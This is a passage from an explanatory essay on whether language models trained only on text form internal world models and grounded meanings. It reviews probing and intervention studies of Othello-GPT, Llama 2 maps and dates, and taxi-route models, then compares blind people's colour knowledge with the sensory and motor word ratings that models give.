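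Second, the information may be present without affecting what the model writes. Brain scans of people reading "kick" raised the same problem. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations to represent a different situation, such as a full chest, and letting the model continue the text. If it then writes sentences that fit a full chest, although the text still implies an empty one, the representation influences the output.

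### Beakers, chests and keys

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used both methods in a direct response to Bender and Koller. They took BART and T5, two models pretrained on large text collections, and trained them further on two kinds of short text. The Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then give human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. The TextWorld texts come from a program that generates text-based games with rooms, chests and keys.

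Linear probes then had to judge which statements about each beaker or object were true at the end of the text.

| What the probe had to get right | BART | T5 | Untrained network | Assuming nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One beaker | 75.0% | 75.5% | 64.9% | 62.7% |
| All the beakers | 7.6% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| One object or pair of objects in a game | 95.2% | 96.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Everything in a game | 48.7% | 53.8% | 11.3% | 9.7% |

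The results for the games are much better than those from the untrained network. The advantage for single beakers is only about ten points, and the probes rarely got every beaker right.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues wrote two texts with the same starting contents. The first ended with the first beaker being emptied, and the second ended with the second beaker being emptied. In the activations for the first text, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. The result represented both beakers as empty, a situation neither text described. T5's next instruction was then consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the original texts. For BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%.

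The TextWorld texts contain something close to grounding, because the game's replies accurately describe what each action did. The Alchemy texts give the starting contents and the instructions, but never the result. Even when T5 had no further training on the Alchemy texts, the probe got 74.1% of individual beakers right, so most of what it found came from ordinary web text.

These situations were much simpler than the coconut catapult example and involved only a handful of objects, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also could not tell whether errors in the text the models generated came from errors in the models' representations. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions instead of by probes and reported less favourable results, which suggests that models either fail to represent the state of the world or fail to use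 that representation.

### An Othello board made of moves

The strongest early evidence came from a much smaller world, the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on game records that contained only the names of squares, such as "C5" and "E6". One version learned from about 110,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

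The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe was wrong about only 1.7% at best, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The more powerful probe was therefore probably detecting a representation of the board that the network had learned in training, since it could not work out the board accurately from an untrained network's activations.

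The linear probes' failure turned out to depend on how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and others, reported a closely related representation that linear probes can read. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels switch every turn. A failed probe may therefore only show that the researchers labelled the state differently from how the model represents it.

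Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. They repeated this in several successive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board. They then compared the legal moves on the changed board with an equal number of the model's most likely moves, counting as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Judged against the changed board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

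They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, because the boards could never have occurred in its training data. This is very good evidence that the model computed legal moves from a representation of the board.

The training text contained no board, colours or rules, so this comes close to learning from pure form. But the text was unusually informative, because every game obeyed the rules and the moves so far completely determine the board, whereas English sentences leave most of a situation unsaid. The text also left some things undetermined, such as whether column A is on the left or the right.

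### Latitudes and death dates

Othello-GPT learned only one game, so Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of place and time in Llama 2, a family of ordinary language models. They gave the base models the names of places, people, works and news events. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or the date of each death, release or headline.

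The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the share of other items whose predictions were closer to the true value than the item's own prediction. Guessing would give a share of 0.5.

| Names | Number | R² | Error, normal test | Error, whole region or period left out |
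|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The last column matters because the map might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model's activations indicated only which country a place was in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of France. That would produce a fairly good map even if the model represented no other geography.

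Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left a whole country out of the probes' training data and tested the probes on places in that country. The errors more than doubled but were still much smaller than random guessing would give. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents locations. They could not rule out that the model has features for larger regions, which a probe could combine to get the same result. When they left out a borough of New York City, the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

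The evidence that the model uses these representations is weaker than for Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that respond to a place's location or an event's date. They set one such "time neuron" in the smallest Llama 2 model to different fixed values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, a film or a book was written. Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They used nine random neurons as a comparison. The experiment shows that the neuron can affect an answer about dates, but not that the model relies on a timeline when it reasons about history.

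Llama 2's training text probably stated many of these coordinates and dates outright, since encyclopedias do. It also contained less direct clues, because people often mention neighbouring places together. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, a place nobody has visited. So a map inside a language model is good evidence that text can convey geography, but the text already expressed much of that geography in words and numbers.

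### Following a robot through a program

Bender and Koller said that a model trained only on code could not learn to execute it. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a related idea with Karel, a simple teaching language whose programs move a robot around a grid. Their programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

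Jin and Rinard trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 random programs, each six to ten commands long. Before each program, the training text gave five grids and what each looked like after the program had run, but never the grids in between. After training, they gave the model new pairs of grids, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote turned every starting grid into its final grid.

Probes used the model's activations as it wrote a program to predict the robot's position and direction after each command, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes became more accurate during the second half of training, as the model wrote correct programs more often. But the activations might have contained only a list of the commands, and the probes might have learned to work out the robot's state from that list.

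Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped "turn left" and "turn right". In another, they scrambled the meanings more thoroughly, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They calculated what the robot's states would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict them from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

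| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | Commands scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network, 1 layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small neural network, 2 layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the activations fit the true meanings better than the false ones. However, the most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points when Jin and Rinard swapped left and right, and 6.2 when they scrambled the commands, so much of its 82% might come from the probe's own computation. The test also doesn't show that the model used the robot's position to write its programs, because they changed only the meanings the probes had to learn, not the model's activations.

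The pairs of grids are much like the unit tests that Bender and Koller had accepted as partial grounding, provided a developer prepared the learner for them. Jin and Rinard gave their model no such preparation beyond next-token training. Their experiment is good evidence that the preparation isn't necessary, but it isn't evidence that a model can learn what programs do from code without examples of running it.

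### Valid directions through an impossible city

A program can make legal moves almost all the time without representing the board, so Othello-GPT's legal moves alone don't show that it represents one. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, a move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, without any information about the board.

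Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this example to argue for stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If the sequences lead to different states, the model should allow continuations after one that it rejects after the other, which they call distinction.

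They applied these tests to three models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from the shortest routes between two points, another from the shortest routes after random changes to the lengths of streets, and the third from routes that wandered at random.

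| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded up from just under 100%. The first model also found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of points it had not seen in training. A driver with a map would have little trouble with an occasional detour, but when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the model's turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

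Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the third model's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors did not seem to explain the flaws in the model's map.

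On the same tests, an Othello model trained on random games did well and handled detours almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed on detours immediately. This supports the claim that the first model had learned the board. Large language models were less consistent on a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a full answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression because it often allowed different further clues after two descriptions that left the same seating arrangements possible.

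### Finding the map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed the conclusion that the map inside the model trained on random routes was incoherent. They could read 99.6% of the intersections they tested from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the position recorded in the activations to a different intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test this way, the model chose the correct turn from the new position more than half the time. The model's internal map was therefore largely correct, and the model used it to choose turns.

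The model had more trouble keeping its place on the map. It squeezed the representations of more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so they overlapped. On long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position grew weaker. The signal for a wrong intersection could then become the strongest, and the model might turn onto a street that didn't exist. This explains how a model with a good map could produce the strange city. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of routes with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so some failures remained.

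The two models trained on shortest routes did much worse. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the same standard of accuracy, and the models failed almost every detour test. The original criticism therefore still applies to these two models. Random routes include turns that a sensible driver would never take, while a model trained only on good routes may never need a full map. People's writing is probably more like the good routes, since it leaves out much that no one has a reason to say.

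The training objective may matter too. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models trained on random routes. The one that also learned to predict its own next internal state represented the connections between intersections more accurately (94.8% versus 81.9%).

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also represent enough of the world for one task and not enough for another. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton's laws later explained them and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to test whether it would learn Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

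They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues used software to find the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five didn't include the distance at all.

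The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the program that recovered Newton's law received the true masses, positions and velocities, while the orbit model received only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no one could work it out from these data. But the data do contain distance, so the missing masses don't explain why the model's formula leaves distance out. A more serious limitation is that predicting orbits may not require forces, since Kepler predicted them without using forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the reason for the failure as an open research question. Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity in 2023 with a different kind of network, but they built Newton's laws of motion into it.

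Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong but still produced one that allowed exactly the right next moves. They seemed to treat different boards with the same legal moves as similar. This grouping may suggest that a model has learned a collection of rules, but it does not by itself show that the model lacks a map. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model with the accurate map, where it even helped, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits can still make a legal turn.

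### Matching pictures to words without labels

A text-trained model might represent dogs, wolves and teapots well and still have no connection to pictures of them. Bender and Koller illustrated this gap with an example of unpaired photographs and text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to think that a model could close the gap without labels. They reported that as vision models and language models get larger, the models' measures of which things are similar increasingly match. They proposed that models of different kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named this hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

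If this is right, similarities alone might be enough to match pictures with words. In the invented example below, the distances between three unlabelled pictures come from a vision model, and the distances between three words come from a language model.

| Pictures | Distance | Words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.2 | dog and wolf | 0.3 |
| P and R | 0.8 | dog and teapot | 0.8 |
| Q and R | 0.9 | wolf and teapot | 0.9 |

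If P is the dog, Q the wolf and R the teapot, the distances differ by a total of only 0.1. Swapping the dog and the wolf raises the total to 0.3, while any match in which R is not the teapot gives at least 1.1. The teapot is therefore easy to pick out, but a small measurement error could confuse the dog with the wolf. The search also quickly becomes difficult as items are added, because ten pictures and ten words can be matched in 3,628,800 ways.

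Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, developed a faster search and tried it with many models on four datasets. They found correct matches in many cases and, without any labelled pictures, built an image classifier that did better than trivial guessing. However, they also developed a way to select sets of items likely to match well, so these successes don't show that the method works for an arbitrary vocabulary.

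This is evidence that unpaired text and pictures contain some information about which words refer to what. But it is much less than Bender and Koller asked for, because finding the picture of a dog is easier than counting how many dogs are jumping, and a separate program did the matching, not the language model. A strict test would also need a vision model that had never learned from captions or labels, since these already connect pictures with words.

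The broader claim about convergence has met several objections. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence concerned whole groups of pictures, and shows that choosing particular ones can change how well vision and language models agree. A high average may therefore hide many pictures on which they disagree.

Another problem is how to measure the similarity between networks, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reconsiders. Some measures rise with the number of activations even when the networks have nothing in common, and larger models usually have more activations. Small test sets can also make models look more alike than they are. Among a thousand pictures, the closest match to a spaniel may be any other dog, but among millions the match has to be much more precise. *Back into Plato's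 Cave* (2026) re-examines convergence at this larger scale.

A 2025 paper by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues challenged the more general assumption that better performance brings better representations. They compared networks that drew the same picture. Those trained in the usual way were far more disorganised inside than those that had evolved step by step, with people choosing among the results. The networks were tiny, but the comparison shows that networks with the same output can have different internal structures.

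Even if vision models and language models really are converging, they might be doing so because both reflect the world, or because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Either explanation could account for a program's ability to match words to pictures, but only the first would support the claim that the models are approaching a representation of reality.

### How to tell a map from a collection of rules

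A collection of local rules could produce accurate output, a successful probe and even one successful intervention. Better evidence would be a representation with several effects that fit together. Suppose a model reads that Ann's only key is in the blue box and that she needs it to open the cellar. Researchers could change the activations to represent the key as being in the red box, then ask where it is, which box Ann should take with her, and whether she could still get into the cellar if the blue box fell into a river. If only the first answer changed, they would probably have found a rule for naming boxes. If all the answers changed as they should, including in stories unlike any in the training data, the model would very likely be using a representation of the situation.

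The representation should also not depend on how the model reached it. Whether someone puts the key straight into the blue box or moves it through three other boxes first, the model should expect the same things to be possible afterwards. The representation should distinguish situations that differ only in a detail that matters later, such as whether the key fits the cellar door. It should also help the model learn a new task about the same story from a few examples, which is where the orbit model failed.

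A model could fail some of these tests and still have part of what it needs. Beckmann and colleagues recommend asking separately what a model represents, how well it keeps track of the current situation and whether it uses this information, instead of asking whether it "has a world model". The taxi model trained on random routes did well on representation but tracked the current situation unreliably. Othello-GPT did well on nearly everything except new tasks, though the evidence on new tasks comes from other models trained on the same game. Both learned small worlds with fixed rules, where researchers could check every state. For ordinary English, the experiments on beakers, places and dates each cover only part of this list.

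## What text leaves out of sensory and bodily experience

Text can convey where cities are, but it is harder to see how it could convey what red looks like or how a hand closes around a cup. John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts his example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and correctly says so, but thinks "yellow" means the flower's texture.

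People born blind use colour words, so psychologists can test whether Locke was right by asking them about colour. Their answers also give some idea of how much a speaker can learn from other people's language about a sense they lack.

### Colours and verbs of seeing

Researchers often ask people how similar pairs of colours are, then have a computer place the colour names on a map so that similar ones are close together. For sighted people, this produces the colour wheel. Marmor (1978) describes an earlier study in which blind people's answers varied a lot and yielded only a warm cluster and a cool one. Marmor's own participants, 16 college students blind from birth, gave answers that produced an approximate colour wheel.

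Blind people also understand that colours come in degrees. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 blind and 15 sighted adults rated how natural it sounds to call one object "redder" than another. Both groups found this most natural for two red mugs, less natural for a red and a purple one, and least natural for a red and a blue one. The similarity of the colours affected the sighted group's ratings more.

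Verbs of seeing show even closer agreement. Researchers asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to judge how similar in meaning the verbs were in a total of 2,041 pairs. For visual verbs such as "peek", the two groups' judgments were indistinguishable, as was the amount of variation between individuals. The blind participants agreed with each other more than the sighted ones did about verbs of touch and verbs for making sounds, such as "boom".

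So Locke was wrong about what blind people can learn, but a person can know a fact about colour without using it. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which blind and sighted people judged how similar common objects are. The two groups' judgments correlated at above 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to take colour into account, even those who knew that bananas are yellow.

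### Animals that few people have touched

Kim and colleagues tested knowledge of animals' appearance with 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The table gives the correlation between the blind and sighted groups' piles. The last column measures how easy each property was to put into words, and is higher when sighted people described their piles with fewer different words and agreed on which to use.

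| Property | Agreement between blind and sighted | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants knew least about colour, although it is the easiest property to describe, which suggests that they did not learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer appearance from what kind of animal something is and where it lives. A person who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not what colour it is. The blind group's colour piles followed evolutionary relationships to some extent, while the sighted group's did not, as if the blind participants had assumed that related animals have similar colours.

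This is good evidence of inference but weaker evidence that descriptions don't matter. Sighted people can easily say that an elephant is grey, but they rarely have a reason to. Blind people may know little about animals' colours because they seldom hear about them.

A later study by Judy Kim and others separated facts from explanations more clearly. According to Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, it mainly asked what colour an object usually is and how likely two examples of it are to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with each other about the usual colour more than blind people did, but both groups did equally well at judging whether two examples would match. Both expected two fire engines to match more often than two pairs of trousers, and gave similar reasons. Some blind participants thought polar bears are black, to absorb heat in the cold. They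 were wrong about the fur, but their explanation was sensible, and polar bears do have black skin.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested such reasoning with manufactured objects in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours served a purpose for only one of the objects. On average, each blind participant's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both blind and sighted participants judged that the objects that benefited from having many colours would have more of them. One blind participant explained that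 fairy tale books are for children, and that colours grab a child's attention.

Some facts about colour are arbitrary and cannot be inferred. Most blind people know that American school buses are yellow, but someone must have told them. Hauptman and colleagues report that in one study, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, while all the sighted participants did.

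Other differences are in fine detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports, for example, that blind and sighted people both rank elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people rank bears above cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups' similarity judgments differ more for birds, such as a crow and a dove, than for places, such as a swamp and a bay. People who have never seen these things therefore have much of the same knowledge as sighted people, but in less detail where examples differ mainly in appearance.

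### Blind speakers still have bodies

These findings are weaker evidence about text-only models because blind people still have bodies, and may use their other senses to understand words about sight. Dreyfus gave this reason when he discussed Madeleine, who was also blind from birth. One study found that blind adults organise colours by temperature. If "red is warm" helps someone place red near orange, they are relying partly on having felt warmth. Trott is more doubtful that blind people base their knowledge of colour on other senses. Even if he is right, blind people's experience of learning other words may have taught them how language relates to things.

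Blind people's experience of handling objects matters for some concepts. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants had to convey words silently with gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects they could not handle, but just as often for objects they could. For "banana", people in both groups might start by miming peeling one.

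The comparison can also be unfair to blind people. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. The phrase "yellow banana" may therefore appear thousands of times in a model's training text, while a blind person hears it occasionally. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, areas at the back of the brain normally used for vision also respond to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for processing it.

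Blind people still experience movement. Studies of blind speakers can therefore show how well language makes up for missing sight, but not how well it makes up for missing bodily experience in a learner that has never lifted, kicked or swallowed anything.

### Colour wheels from text

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT and two similar text-trained models had learned the structure that blind people seem to learn. They used data in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names. Each sample has a position in a standard colour space, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. Abdou and colleagues put the names into sentences such as "the skirt is red" and recorded the models' activations for each name. They then checked whether the names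 of colours that look more alike also had more similar activations.

They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24. Ignoring ties, the two rankings matched on which of two colour pairs was more similar around 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the match disappeared. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, so most of this structure does not require a sophisticated model.

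The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. It was worse for colour names that often appear in set phrases such as "Red Army", and better for those that describe many different nouns. It was not measurably better for names that appear more often in sentences of the form "the banana is yellow". The models, like blind people, therefore seem to have learned about colours mostly from something other than direct statements. However, blind people reason about causes, while the models may only have used patterns in how words occur together.

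*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) asked later models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli. Each prompt described the task and gave three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with people's judgments. The table gives the best model's correlation for each kind of stimulus.

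| Stimuli | Correlation with people | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the sound of different instruments) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The score for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human sample agreed at only 0.46. The models had not been trained on the human data for pitch or consonants, which Marjieh and colleagues collected themselves.

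However, the three highest scores are all for stimuli that can be specified with numbers. The prompts gave colours as codes such as #FF0000, whose digits give the amounts of red, green and blue. A model can work out that two codes are close without any information about how the colours look. Tastes such as quinine and instruments such as the cello have only names, and the models did much worse on them. Arithmetic doesn't explain all the results, because the models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. But the models could have learned this from books about music, which explain octaves at length but rarely describe how an oboe sounds different from a clarinet.

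Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. This makes sense for the text-only models, since a better model might find more. It is less secure for GPT-4, which they say also learned from images.

### Ratings of several thousand words

In the most extensive comparison, which covers far more than colours, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 English words on 18 features, then compared the ratings with those of thousands of people. Seven features, such as how exciting or how pleasant a word is, do not directly concern the senses or movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern movements of different body parts. The original questions were about how much the rater experiences something, and they produced replies that the models have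 no body, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much "human beings" experience it.

The table counts the cases in which a model's agreement with individual people was not clearly lower than people's agreement with each other.

| Features | Example | Cases where the model was not clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | How exciting is "flower"? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience "flower" by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
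| Motor | How much do people experience "flower" with the torso? | 2 of 20 |

Human raters vary a good deal, so a model whose ratings are close to the average will agree with each rater better than the raters agree with each other. This makes the comparison lenient, and the models' many failures on sensory and motor features more convincing. All six successes on those features were GPT-4's, which agreed with individual raters about touch, sight and hand movements more closely than they agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues also compared how the models and people organised whole groups of words. The OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but much less well on motor features. The Google models were about equally weak on sensory and motor features.

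A model's ratings can correlate strongly or weakly with human ratings for reasons that have little to do with sensory knowledge. In an invented example, people and two models rate four words from 0 to 5 for how strongly each word relates to smell.

| Word | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| rose | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| sock | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| algebra | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

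Xu and colleagues used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the words when sorted by rating. Model A scores a perfect 1.0 because it puts the words in the same order as people do, though most of its ratings are far too low. Model B's ratings are much closer to people's, but it scores 0.8 because it reverses the order of coffee and rose.

Both models can estimate how much people smell coffee without knowing what it smells like, because text contains quite good information about which senses people use. A high correlation therefore shows that a model has learned which senses matter for which words, but not that it could recognise a smell or even describe one accurately. A low correlation could mean that the model lacks the information or that it has trouble turning it into a number.

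Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, provides some support for the second explanation. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study in which fine-tuning on part of the human ratings substantially improved a model's sensory and motor ratings. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) investigates this kind of improvement. A model can't learn much about bodies from a few thousand numbers, so if it also improves on words that were not in the fine-tuning data, it probably already had much of the relevant information and had not been using it for the task.

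Newer and larger models also do better without fine-tuning. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger OpenAI models gave more human-like ratings, though GPT-4o still rated hearing, touch and internal sensations higher than people did. Xu and colleagues collected their OpenAI ratings in mid-2023 and used the first version of Gemini, so their figures describe early models.

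### What pictures add

If text lacks sensory information, adding pictures should help most with visual features. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. They assumed the newer model in each pair had learned from text and images, and the older one from text alone. They used human ratings to measure how closely each feature is related to vision. Ease of imagining something is closely related (0.69), while taste is not (0.01). GPT-4's largest improvements were mostly on features related to vision. How closely a feature is related to vision accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between features for GPT-4, and 26% for Gemini.

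Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. That would require two models that differ only in whether they learned from pictures, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways as well. Xu and colleagues report that, in their own check, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and they count this as support for their general conclusion that models struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its performance makes their image-based explanation less likely, unless training text written by image-trained models helped it.

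The results for colour don't show that training on images helps, either. In Marjieh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 improved on the average of the earlier models by 0.15 for colours, but by 0.16 for pitch and taste, which images should not affect. In preliminary experiments by Abdou and colleagues, two models trained on text and images or video gave results similar to those of the text-only models.

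Smaller models provide better evidence that images help. Trott describes a 2018 study in which a model used a large text collection and images from Google to predict how similar people find two words. It did best with concrete words when it relied mainly on images, and with abstract words when it relied mainly on text. Images therefore contain useful information about concrete words, but it is unclear how much they add once a model has been trained on trillions of words.

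### Knowledge, precision or experience

Large models seem to know most plain facts about appearance. According to Hauptman and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly says that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink, while smaller models may call a banana green because writers mention unusual colours more often than expected ones. They describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, but although the version they used didn't accept pictures as input, it could still have learned from some in training. Still, DeepSeek-V3's similar ratings suggest that text can supply much of this knowledge.

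The gap researchers have measured is mainly in precision. Models are usually roughly right about which senses and body parts a word involves, but less accurate about how strongly it involves them, especially for movement. Blind people's knowledge of animals shows a similar pattern, though they may know fewer colours and explain them better.

None of these tests measures experience. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers find no measurable difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems, there is little basis to claim that grounding matters to the question at hand. That is reasonable for questions about behaviour, but a model could score perfectly on word ratings without ever having smelled coffee. Experience may also change how a person stores knowledge without changing the answers. *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think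 about colour?* (Young, 2019) reports that "red" and "justice" involve different brain regions in sighted people, while in blind people "red" involves the same region as abstract concepts. Barsalou's theory that concepts reuse traces of perception would lead us to expect such a difference. But blind people can still talk about red, so they can understand much of what others say about it without that trace of seeing.

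The embodiment thesis holds that a system without a body understands nothing, so it predicted a greater failure than imprecise ratings. A milder version, which says that bodily experience makes concepts richer and more exact, fits the poor motor ratings well. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues came close to this milder version in 2020 with their example of the orange and the baseball. A text-only model has, by definition, never felt anything, so this does not count as a successful prediction of any theory.

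Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor ratings may also be poor because people rarely write about how they move. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical text-only models, one on many more physiotherapy manuals, dance lessons and climbing guides. If that model's motor ratings became as good as its emotion ratings, the cause of the poor ratings would be what people usually write down, not the lack of a body.

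## The limit predicted now is the physical world

The tests of words about movement asked models only for ratings. Yann LeCun now looks for the models' limit in movement itself. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that understanding language "turns out to be easy", but that machines still have a long way to go before they understand the real world. As evidence, he said no robot can do what a 10-year-old can and no car can drive itself everywhere.

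### From a question about a table to clearing one

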